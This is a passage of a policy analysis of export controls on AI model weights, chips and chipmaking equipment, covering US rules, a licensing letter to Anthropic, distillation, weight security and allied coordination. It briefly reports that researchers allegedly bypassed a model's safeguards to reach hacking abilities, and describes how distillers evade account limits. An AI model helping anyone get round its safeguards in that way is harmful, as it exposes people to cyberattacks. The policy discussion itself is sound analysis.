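Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI reviewed the existing rules in 2026 and concluded that international standards leave the status of AI models open to interpretation. An exporter has to ask whether a model counts as "software" or "technology", and each has a separate test.

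Software needs a licence if a control list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for developing, producing or using a controlled item. A model that an arms company has trained to steer one type of missile would clearly meet the second test, but a general-purpose model that can write guidance code among many other tasks probably would not.

Wassenaar defines technology as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. Its examples include blueprints, formulae and "models", though governments chose that word long before it was associated with AI. Information needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that the list describes. Brockmann thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would rarely qualify, because they have so many uses. Training data and finished weights are more likely to qualify, because developers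 select and label data for a particular purpose. Many arms manufacturers build their own data sets, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

Both tests suit specialised military models much better than the general ones that worry governments most. German officials could not call the equipment Kolb sold to Samarra "specially designed" because it came from a catalogue, and a general model is also a catalogue product. Brockmann adds that states interpret "specially designed" differently, so one regime member may require a licence where another does not.

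Software and information "in the public domain" are generally exempt, so a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download usually needs no licence. A catch-all control can still apply to unlisted models, but only if they are destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, for missiles to deliver them, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. The control also depends on someone knowing about that use. H+H had good reason to suspect what its one Iraqi customer was making, but a company with millions of users knows very little about most of them.

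Brockmann expects officials to enforce export rules through audits and digital forensics, because they cannot see the transfers. Some exporters may not realise they are exporting.

### The rule of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to settle the question by adding model weights to the American control list, which CSIS notes had not covered them before. The new entry applied to closed-weight models, whose developers do not release the weights. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations. A developer running 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of their top speed would reach it in about 98 days.

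As with chips, officials now had a number to check, but this one measures the computation used to train a model, which is only an indirect guide to what the model can do. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control by citing intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. A small model trained on chemical or biological data might pose the weapons risk while falling well below the threshold.

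In the rule's legal text, BIS (2025), the agency claimed authority over weights that a company produced abroad in a data centre equipped with controlled American chips, and over modified versions of those weights. Companies from a group of favoured countries could receive weights without an individual licence if they stored them securely and outside China and other embargoed countries. BIS also warned cloud companies to ask any foreign customer training such a model on their chips whether it planned to export the model.

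No exporter had to comply with the weights control, because the Commerce Department announced two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline that it would not enforce the rule. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports the official reasons: the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. These complaints fit the rule's limits on chip sales to most countries better than its control on weights, which would have affected few developers.

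The rule then remained in law for 18 months but was not enforced. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the auditor of the US Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department was acting as though it were not. GAO also decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS had sent the White House a replacement on 26 February but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November 2026 rule on chips and data centres deleted the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster reports, and did not replace it.

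### The letter to Anthropic

In the meantime the government had found another way to restrict models. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed a letter to Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's most capable models. "Foreign person" included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

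Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials were reportedly concerned that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and reached its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

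Such "is-informed" letters privately tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce officials had used them fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never this broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two other new features. The letter controlled the model itself, whereas the 2025 rule had controlled a model's weights. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014 had concluded that remote use of software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada,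 sued to have the letter set aside.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. Four days later he lifted the controls altogether but kept the option of restoring them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. An executive order from early June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

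By December 2026, the United States had replaced a published list entry with voluntary cooperation and the possibility of another letter. Developers have a strong reason to cooperate if they could otherwise lose their customers overnight. But a private letter gives other companies little idea of what is forbidden, and allied governments cannot copy a standard they have not seen. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

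Within hours of the letter, a company with hundreds of millions of users withdrew its best models, whereas German officials needed a lucky find at Frankfurt airport to interrupt H+H's deliveries. The company could act so quickly because it still had the only authorised copies of the weights and its users reached the models through its servers. A similar letter would have achieved much less if a foreign customer had already downloaded the weights.

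### Deliberate transfer and open publication

A licence works best when a developer deliberately sends weights to a foreign subsidiary, customer or data centre. Officials then know the exporter, the recipient and the file, and can refuse the transfer or attach conditions. Very few companies can train a leading model, so a licensing office could give each application far more time than the BAW gave H+H's. A dishonest developer could still send the file without asking. Since November 2026 the United States has had no list entry that generally requires a licence for such a transfer, so officials would have to use a catch-all, a letter or a restriction on the recipient.

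American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". This matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends the plans that universities and defence companies already use, which cover staff screening, access limits and records of who used what. Such records would also help an auditor trace a suspicious transfer.

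Open publication largely escapes licensing. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the January 2025 control covered only closed weights, and BIS's accompanying security conditions expressly left developers free to publish their weights. A developer would therefore have needed permission to send its weights to a company in Dubai, but not to post them online, where that company could download them.

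The government could in principle require a licence for publication too. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. If courts did treat weights as speech, the government would find it much harder to justify requiring a licence to publish them than to send them privately to a foreign company.

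Timing matters even more because developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. People can copy, alter and share the file, and a later order to the developer does not remove those copies.

According to McGuire, the best open-weight models are Chinese, which makes such models a problem for a supplier regime as well as for American law. The 2025 rule claimed authority over some foreign weights, but its exemption for open models covered foreign ones too. Even if Washington dropped the exemption, a Chinese developer would have little reason to apply for an American licence. An agreement within Wassenaar or the MTCR would not bind the developer either. Such an agreement could still keep the strongest closed models out of circulation for some months, giving companies time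 to repair software before attackers had similar tools.

### Theft and distillation

Export licensing does little to stop theft of model weights, because a thief will not apply for a licence. Prosecutors can add an export offence to the charges if they catch him, but he has usually broken other laws by then and may be in a country that will not extradite him. Over a fast, unmonitored connection, he could also transfer the file before an official has read the first report of a break-in.

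Licensing can reduce the risk of theft indirectly, because officials can refuse a transfer to a badly protected data centre or require better security first. This protects only the copy sent abroad, since the developer needs no export licence to keep the original at its headquarters.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never obtains the original weights, and its model may be worse at anything the questions did not cover. It also needs its own chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. But a million answers of 1,000 words each come to only about 6 gigabytes of text, less than 1 per cent of the terabyte in the earlier example.

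On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and no law forbids it as such. The dispute is over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

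It is uncertain how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. Each side has an interest in its account, because the more distillation explains, the less credit Chinese developers get for their progress.

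Existing export law covers individual answers better than it covers distillation. Just Security's article on outputs argues that an answer needs a licence if it contains controlled technical information, whether a person or a model wrote it. The developer would probably count as the exporter. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions, and each produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled military data. The testers did not check the answers by building anything. But a company that wants to distil a model can ask about mathematics, programming and everyday reasoning. The value comes from collecting a million answers, each of which would be legal to export.

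The legal theory behind the Anthropic letter would reach distillation, because the company doing it needs access to the model. But applying the theory would still depend on the developer knowing who its users are. Just Security notes that users can falsify their location and conceal their identity, and a Chinese company could buy access through a firm elsewhere, much as chip smugglers use front companies. Developers can look for accounts that systematically ask unusually many questions, then slow them down or close them, but a determined customer can spread the questions over thousands of accounts.

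### Drawings, training and help on site

None of these writers compares model weights with Iraq's purchases, but intangible transfer is an old weakness of export controls. Iraq bought knowledge as well as goods, including training from Pilot Plant and technical advice from H+H. Customs officers could do little about a conversation in a workshop or drawings in a briefcase, and West German law left much of this help uncontrolled until August 1990.

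The parallel ends after the transfer. Even after Hinze had delivered everything in the contract, Iraq needed his help to use its machines, so he could have set the programme back by withholding that help. Copied weights run wherever there is enough hardware, and the developer cannot recall them or stop them from working by refusing advice.

A file of model weights may also replace some of the technical help that buyers need later. Just Security's article describes a future adversary with "an on-demand technical consultant" that can troubleshoot and improve designs. Hinze did similar work for the Iraqis, but a model would not need a visa or a phone line and could not be arrested. Current models may not be reliable enough to help with difficult hardware, and somebody would still have to do the physical work.

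A buyer of weights still needs skilled engineers to run a very large model across many chips. China has such engineers, but a small criminal group may not. The copied model also does not improve as the original developer releases better ones, so if export rules aim to keep a lead over China, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year or so. Its age hardly matters if the rules aim to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists, because the model can still do whatever made it dangerous.

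### Guarding the weights

Security standards for developers address theft directly, and governments can impose them at home without any agreement on exports. The 2025 rule set detailed standards for data centres abroad, including annual checks by outside assessors, staff vetting and dedicated machines for storing weights. It also banned windows in the server areas and required guards or alarms with a 15-minute response time.

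One condition required operators to limit how fast data could leave through every connection from which someone might obtain the weights. If a connection was still fast enough to leak the whole file within six months, they could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte model, the six-month threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, far slower than an ordinary home connection. A thief limited to that speed would need half a year to copy a file that an unrestricted data centre link could transfer in 13 minutes, so the operator would have much longer to notice the theft.

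This would do little against distillation. At 63 kilobytes per second, the 6 gigabytes of answers in the earlier example would take just over a day to collect. The developer of a popular model also cannot slow all its output to that rate, because it has to send its paying customers far more text than that every second.

Insiders are another weakness, since some employees need access to the weights to do their jobs. Vetting and record-keeping make theft riskier for insiders, but no standard can rule it out. Security standards also don't help with weights that a developer chooses to publish. The conditions in the 2025 rule applied to weights on the control list, so they covered nothing after BIS deleted the list entry in November 2026. Developers can follow similar standards voluntarily, but the least careful company then determines how hard it is to steal a leading model.

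### Controlling the chips that run a model

Whoever obtains the weights still needs chips to run them, and chips do have to pass through customs. How much chip controls limit the new owner depends on how many chips the intended use requires. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 of them, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. At the roughly $35,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid, those 16 chips would cost about $560,000. The 30,000 chips in the training example would cost over $1 billion.

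Chip controls are therefore much better at stopping someone from training a leading model than from running a single copy. They also limit how widely a model can be used, because a country that wanted to give a stolen model to its whole army, or run thousands of copies as researchers, would need thousands of chips or more, and officials have some chance of noticing purchases of that size. But two servers are easy to hide, and a buyer can rent the equivalent. Sixteen H100s amount to about 2 per cent of the computing power that a data centre may provide to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule requires a licence.

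These controls also depend on governments' willingness to refuse sales. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. China can also run models on Huawei's chips, which American licensing officers do not control.

Chip controls have even less effect on small models. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. Individuals already own millions of these cards. If developers learn to fit a dangerous ability into a model of that size and someone publishes the weights, requiring export licences for the file or the chips will not keep the model from people who already own such a card.

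## Would chip-producing states agree on rules and keep to them?

Chip controls limit what someone can do with a copied model only if every state that could supply the chips, or the machines for making them, refuses to sell. American companies design the leading chips but depend on other countries for much of the manufacturing. The consulting firm Accenture estimates, in a figure cited by CSIS's study of allies' legal powers, that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the finished product reaches its buyer. The states along that route would have to agree on common rules and then keep refusing a very large customer for years.

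### Russia's veto at Wassenaar

All 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement must approve each new entry on its list. They usually have one chance a year, and adding an item can take up to three years even when nobody is trying to block it. Since 2022 the members have failed to adopt several major proposals, according to SIPRI.

The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any such decision would need Russia's own vote. Russia has no reason to leave, because its seat lets it block proposals that might harm its economic or security interests. If the other members tried to force it out, they might lose more members too.

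Even without Russia, Wassenaar would not be well suited to the American policy on China, because its founding document says that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members could presumably list a chip for all destinations and then refuse export licences for China one by one, but they could not agree on a rule that named China. Taiwan, which makes most of the leading AI chips, is also not a member, though it voluntarily follows similar lists.

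The Arrangement still has some value for working out technical definitions, since many members have adopted national controls that the group could not agree on. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes these national controls directly to the Russian veto and reports that the number of states adopting them grew in 2025.

### Matching controls outside the regime

France imposed national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. Britain followed in March and Canada in June. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan expanded their controls on three successive days in September, and Norway added its own in October. Norway said such controls depended on as many countries as possible adopting the same ones, because buyers would otherwise get around them.

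The American rule of 6 September 2024 linked these separate decisions by creating a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. The exception lets exporters ship certain goods to those countries without applying for an individual licence. An American company can sell a listed machine to a Japanese buyer without an application, for example, if Japan controls the same machine. Japanese officials would then decide whether anyone could send it on to a third country. The partner's exporters and importers get faster trade, and BIS has fewer applications to process.

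Eleven countries qualified at first, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia. The exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. South Korea and Taiwan, two of the states that matter most for AI chips, were not among the original eleven.

The licence exception has a clear advantage over the MTCR of 1987, because a government gets the benefit only when it has adopted the matching control or at least announced it. France could call itself a full participant in the MTCR for 43 months before it gave the regime force in French law. But checking that a rule exists reveals little about how officials apply it. West Germany would have passed in August 1989, when its national lists contained every item on the MTCR's list and H+H was still shipping to Iraq.

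The exception also lets the United States decide which controls count as equivalent and change its mind later, whereas a regime's members decide together. CSIS warns that the United States may go back to applying its own law abroad if partners do not keep up.

National lists create a further problem inside the European Union, because goods move freely between its members. A company could legally move a machine from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, used this argument in 2024 to call for a single set of EU controls. Exporters also wanted common rules. Finland's main employers' association complained that Wassenaar's deadlock was producing a patchwork of national rules, and the VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mostly German engineering companies, urged governments to apply the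 controls discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them.

The European Commission proposed in 2024 that EU states should be able to adopt controls they had agreed to at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. In September 2025 the EU added items of this kind to its common dual-use list. The additions apply in all 27 member states, so an exporter gains nothing by first moving the goods to a state with looser controls. German exporters of chemical equipment apparently took this kind of detour in the 1980s.

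These controls apply to all buyers. They let a government refuse a Chinese order but do not commit it to doing so.

### What the allies can do, and what they are willing to do

The CSIS study, written early in President Trump's second term, compares the powers of the states with important roles in chip production. Germany, the least obvious of these states, is home to Zeiss and Trumpf, two key suppliers of the Dutch company ASML (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026).

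| State | Important link | Powers beyond the regimes' lists |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design and some chipmaking machines | Own list, Entity List, bans on whole countries, authority over many foreign-made goods |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon | Own list entries for reasons of public security; no list of restricted buyers |
| Germany | Lasers and optics for ASML | The same as the Netherlands |
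| Japan | Chipmaking machines, including Tokyo Electron's | Own list entries; can restrict buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need | Own list entries, limited power over buyers, a law against transferring industrial technology |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Own list entries, limited power over buyers, some China-wide controls, limits on work for China's chip industry |

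Every ally in the study could therefore put a chip or a machine on a control list without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to list it. The Netherlands did so in June 2023 under an article of EU law that allows controls for public security. Japan used a 1949 law to control 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

Most allies lack powers comparable to America's over particular buyers and uses, or over goods made abroad. Without such powers, a control list is easier to get round. In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea's chip industry. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that the study cites. This was legal, but it undid much of the effect the Japanese government wanted.

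The study also found differences in licensing policy, separate from those in legal powers. American officials reviewed most applications to sell controlled chips to China with a presumption of denial, while Japan reportedly chose not to apply that standard to its new controls on equipment. Two countries can therefore control the same machine and reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

The Dutch and Japanese governments also chose when to impose their controls. They announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. The *Financial Times* found that China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance caused the delay, but concludes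 that a lack of authority cannot fully explain it.

Four to six months is still quick by the MTCR's standards. Two governments with valuable companies at stake agreed to restrict legal and profitable sales, and did so within a year of the American controls. That is better evidence for Wolf and Weinstein's proposed regime of technology producers than anything in the MTCR's first years. However, the two governments acted under heavy American pressure and left the gaps McGuire complains about.

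### How Washington loosened the MTCR's drone rules

The United States proposed the MTCR and used it to press other members to give up sales. Since 2020, the United States has loosened how it applies the rules to large drones three times, and it openly gave commercial competition as a reason.

The United States made the first change in July 2020, when it began to treat slower Category I drones as Category II. It had revised its proposal several times to meet other members' objections, but could not get consensus and acted alone. The Biden administration kept the policy.

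Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who announced the decision, defended it in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* (2020). He argued that a presumption of denial had never been a prohibition, just as courts presume that a defendant is innocent but can still convict on sufficient evidence. He also argued that the rule kept MTCR members out of a growing market and left it to countries that attached fewer conditions to their sales. The United States, he said, would not let its interests be "forever held hostage by consensus decision-making".

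Ford had a reasonable case that the threshold was old. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako, traces it to 1983, when a Pentagon working group chose the 500 kg payload because a specialist at an American weapons laboratory thought the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear power could build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group based the 300 km range on the distances that mattered in Korea. Nobody involved was thinking about slow surveillance drones. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 also played down the danger that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service.

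In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration made the second change, which gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners, for missiles as well as drones. It kept the presumption of denial and did not extend to factories. Karako could not tell whether officials had made any real use of it.

In September 2025 the Trump administration went further and announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the State Department telling Congress that the change would speed up decisions on foreign requests, "opening new markets for the U.S." An anonymous official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading supplier of drones instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China. Reuters also reported that the policy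 would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

The mention of Turkey weakens the argument about irresponsible outsiders, because Turkey is a member of the MTCR. Some of the competition that Washington wanted to beat was coming from inside the regime. Common guidelines were supposed to prevent such competition, as the White House had said in 1987.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing it for missiles. Karako's proposal partly supports this warning. He thinks the United States should replace the presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval when close allies want to buy or build long-range missiles, and should leave the MTCR if the regime cannot accommodate this. He argues on strategic rather than commercial grounds that Russia and China are now the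 main threats and that American allies need the weapons. Each step may have been sensible in itself, but a rule does little to restrain members if they can set it aside whenever they have a sensible reason.

It is hard to call any of this a violation, because the United States acted in public and the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government. But the United States stood to gain sales when it decided the drone rule was out of date, and in 1989 it had held France to a much stricter reading of the same text over rocket motors for Brazil.

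### Approved chip sales and Chinese retaliation

The American government has also relaxed its chip controls. When it made Nvidia's H200 eligible for sale to China, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as the drone policy had done in 2020.

The decision may have had little effect on H200 sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip under its licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its last reported quarter. The decision mattered more to the allies as a precedent. Japan and the Netherlands had restricted their companies in 2023 partly to stop China from making advanced chips, and two years later Washington agreed to sell China such chips directly.

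Washington has used its controls as leverage in trade talks with China, so an ally that gives up sales for security has to worry that the United States will trade the restriction away for something that benefits only itself. The administration has also been harder to consult. The Commerce Department limited travel to Wassenaar meetings and, SIPRI notes, reportedly "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments" in March 2025.

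China, meanwhile, has made it harder for other countries to side with the United States. Since 2023 it has placed export controls on critical minerals and the technology for processing them, first in response to American technology restrictions and later to American tariffs. It has also targeted American allies, restricting exports to Japan after the Japanese prime minister spoke about a possible conflict over Taiwan. It imposed restrictions on some European companies one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese firms accused of supplying Russia's arms industry, though the official reason was arms sales to Taiwan.

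Chinese officials can also learn from licence applications where the next restriction would hurt most, because a European company applying to import a Chinese mineral has to reveal how much it depends on that mineral.

Iraq could take its orders elsewhere, which may have worried the BAW's officials, but it could not shut down West German factories by withholding a raw material. A government that refuses a Chinese order for chipmaking machines risks losing both the order and raw materials its factories need.

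### The AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act

Congress responded to the H200 decision by trying to reduce the president's discretion. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025. It would treat sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries somewhat like arms sales, which Congress can review in advance. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the first draft covered any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). By then, the bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years.

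In the version lawmakers had negotiated by December, the ban would last at least 18 months and cover other companies' chips of the same class. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. BIS had already limited this by regulation in November, but a regulation is easier to withdraw than a statute.

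The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, and its main targets are foreign companies. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 and in the Senate 11 days later. It would work in several steps:

1. Congress bans the export of certain machines to China as a whole, whoever the buyer is. According to McGuire, the ban would include all of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the generation before its most advanced ones. Congress also names five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC and Huawei, whose factories would face wider restrictions.
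2. Allied governments get 150 days to bring their own controls into line.
3. If they do not, the Commerce Department applies American controls to their companies' machines through the foreign direct product rule.
4. A company that ignores those controls could lose access to American technology, pay fines or have assets seized, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

The threat is credible because the legal theory behind it already exists. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip of American origin, and CSIS thinks its definition of American origin is broad enough to cover practically every chip in the world. The MATCH Act would in effect put a time limit on the allies' exemption from such rules.

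Senator Andy Kim, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, described it as a way of "using diplomacy to build a unified, effective approach" with allies, according to Manufacturing Dive. Lawmakers softened one part of the bill during negotiations. The April version prohibited ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the revised version would require it to get American permission.

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December 2026 and objected that it was unilateral and reached beyond American jurisdiction, as Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026) reports. Dutch and other European officials also argue that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner,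 Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that allies must agree on controls and not impose them on one another.

Šefčovič also said that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". McGuire complains largely about sales and services that Dutch and Japanese law permits, whereas leakage normally means illegal sales, so his evidence contradicts Šefčovič less plainly than it seems to. The two sides disagree about what the rules should forbid, and better enforcement of the present rules would not settle that.

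As of 5 December 2026, both bills were close to becoming law. In July, lawmakers moved to add them to the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and Beijing promptly objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire thinks all three measures will probably pass by the end of the year.

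The Dutch news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance of defeating the MATCH Act while it remained part of the defence bill. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December that Jetten would appeal directly to Congress. Late changes are possible. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied for its removal with White House support.

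If the bills pass this month, the allies' deadline will fall around the end of May 2027. The ban on Blackwell sales could lapse in mid-2028, when President Trump would still have about seven months in office.

### Would a small group of producers hold?

Chipmaking machines, like AI chips, come from far fewer suppliers than the goods Iraq bought in West Germany. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and only a few companies make the other important tools. Dutch officials would almost certainly notice what ASML sells, and other governments can read about its sales to China in its accounts, which nobody in Washington could have done with H+H.

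When only one company can supply a machine, its government also loses an excuse that officials used in the 1980s, that a foreign competitor would make the sale anyway. Suppose companies in two countries can fill a Chinese order worth €100 million. If one government refuses, the other country's company may get the money. If only ASML can fill the order, a Dutch refusal costs the same €100 million but stops the sale. Agreement should therefore be easiest to maintain for the most advanced machines and harder for tools such as etching machines, where Tokyo Electron competes with American companies.

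ASML also has less reason to cheat than H+H, which depended on Iraq for more than half of its business. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. Losing all of that would hurt the company, but it would survive.

Governments' incentives are less encouraging. The BAW let H+H's exports through even though the company was insignificant to the German economy. ASML is the most valuable company in Europe, and the Dutch prime minister argues its case in Paris and Washington. When production is concentrated in a few companies, violations are easier to see, but refusing an export licence is expensive for the state concerned. A large company also has less need to deceive its licensing office, because it can ask its government to keep the rules favourable.

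Allied governments also do not fully share the American view of the danger. European governments worry that controls aimed openly at China would provoke it and damage their trade, according to CSIS. Officials who see a customer as a commercial opportunity will interpret a restriction narrowly, as British ministers did with Iraq after 1988. European officials might do the same with China, though this is an inference, and the Dutch government says its export controls are among the strictest in Europe. But if Congress imposes the new rules on the Netherlands, Dutch officials will have to enforce a policy that their prime minister has called unwise.

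American pressure can correct some of this, as it did with France and Italy in the late 1980s, but it works only in one direction. The Netherlands cannot stop the United States from approving H200 exports, just as no MTCR member could stop it from reclassifying drones. A group that relies on its largest member to discipline the others still needs some way to restrain that member. The AI Overwatch Act would provide one for Blackwell chips, but it would be a domestic law with an expiry date, and the allies would have no say in whether Congress renewed it.

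A small group of chip-producing states therefore looks better placed than the MTCR of 1987 to detect violations and, where one company controls a technology, to prevent undercutting. But governments would still be reluctant to sacrifice their own companies' sales.

The first evidence could come from Chinese customs records. A 150-day period is about as long as the delay in 2023, when Chinese companies stocked up on equipment. Unless the final law freezes sales in the meantime, they will have the time and motive to do it again. If Dutch and Japanese shipments to China jump in the spring of 2027, the two governments will have met the deadline but allowed much of the harm it was meant to prevent. Steady or falling shipments would suggest that the governments had begun to restrain sales before they had to.

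After that, how members handle individual applications will reveal more about their commitment than their control lists do. They could tell one another how many Chinese orders they had approved and refused, for which machines and at what value. They could also adopt the MTCR's no-undercut policy, which in its strict form requires every member to refuse a sale that any other member has refused. Karako wants to discard much of the regime but thinks this policy is worth keeping. If a government repeatedly refused valuable orders, including some that Washington had not asked about, that would be good evidence that it accepted the purpose of the controls.

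China will probably test the group by punishing one member at a time. President Macron said beside Jetten that Europe must show solidarity when someone puts economic pressure on a member state. His remark applies as well to Chinese restrictions on minerals as to pressure from the United States, which he did not name. If the other producers share their mineral stocks with a country that China has cut off, that country can keep its controls. If they take over its sales to China instead, that country will probably not refuse China's next order.

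The United States will face its own test when it next wants something from China in a trade negotiation. It has twice replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review when American companies stood to gain. If it refused to relax the controls on Blackwell-class chips after the ban expires, even though relaxing them would bring in billions of dollars and a trade deal, its allies would have a much stronger reason to keep ASML and Tokyo Electron out of the Chinese market.
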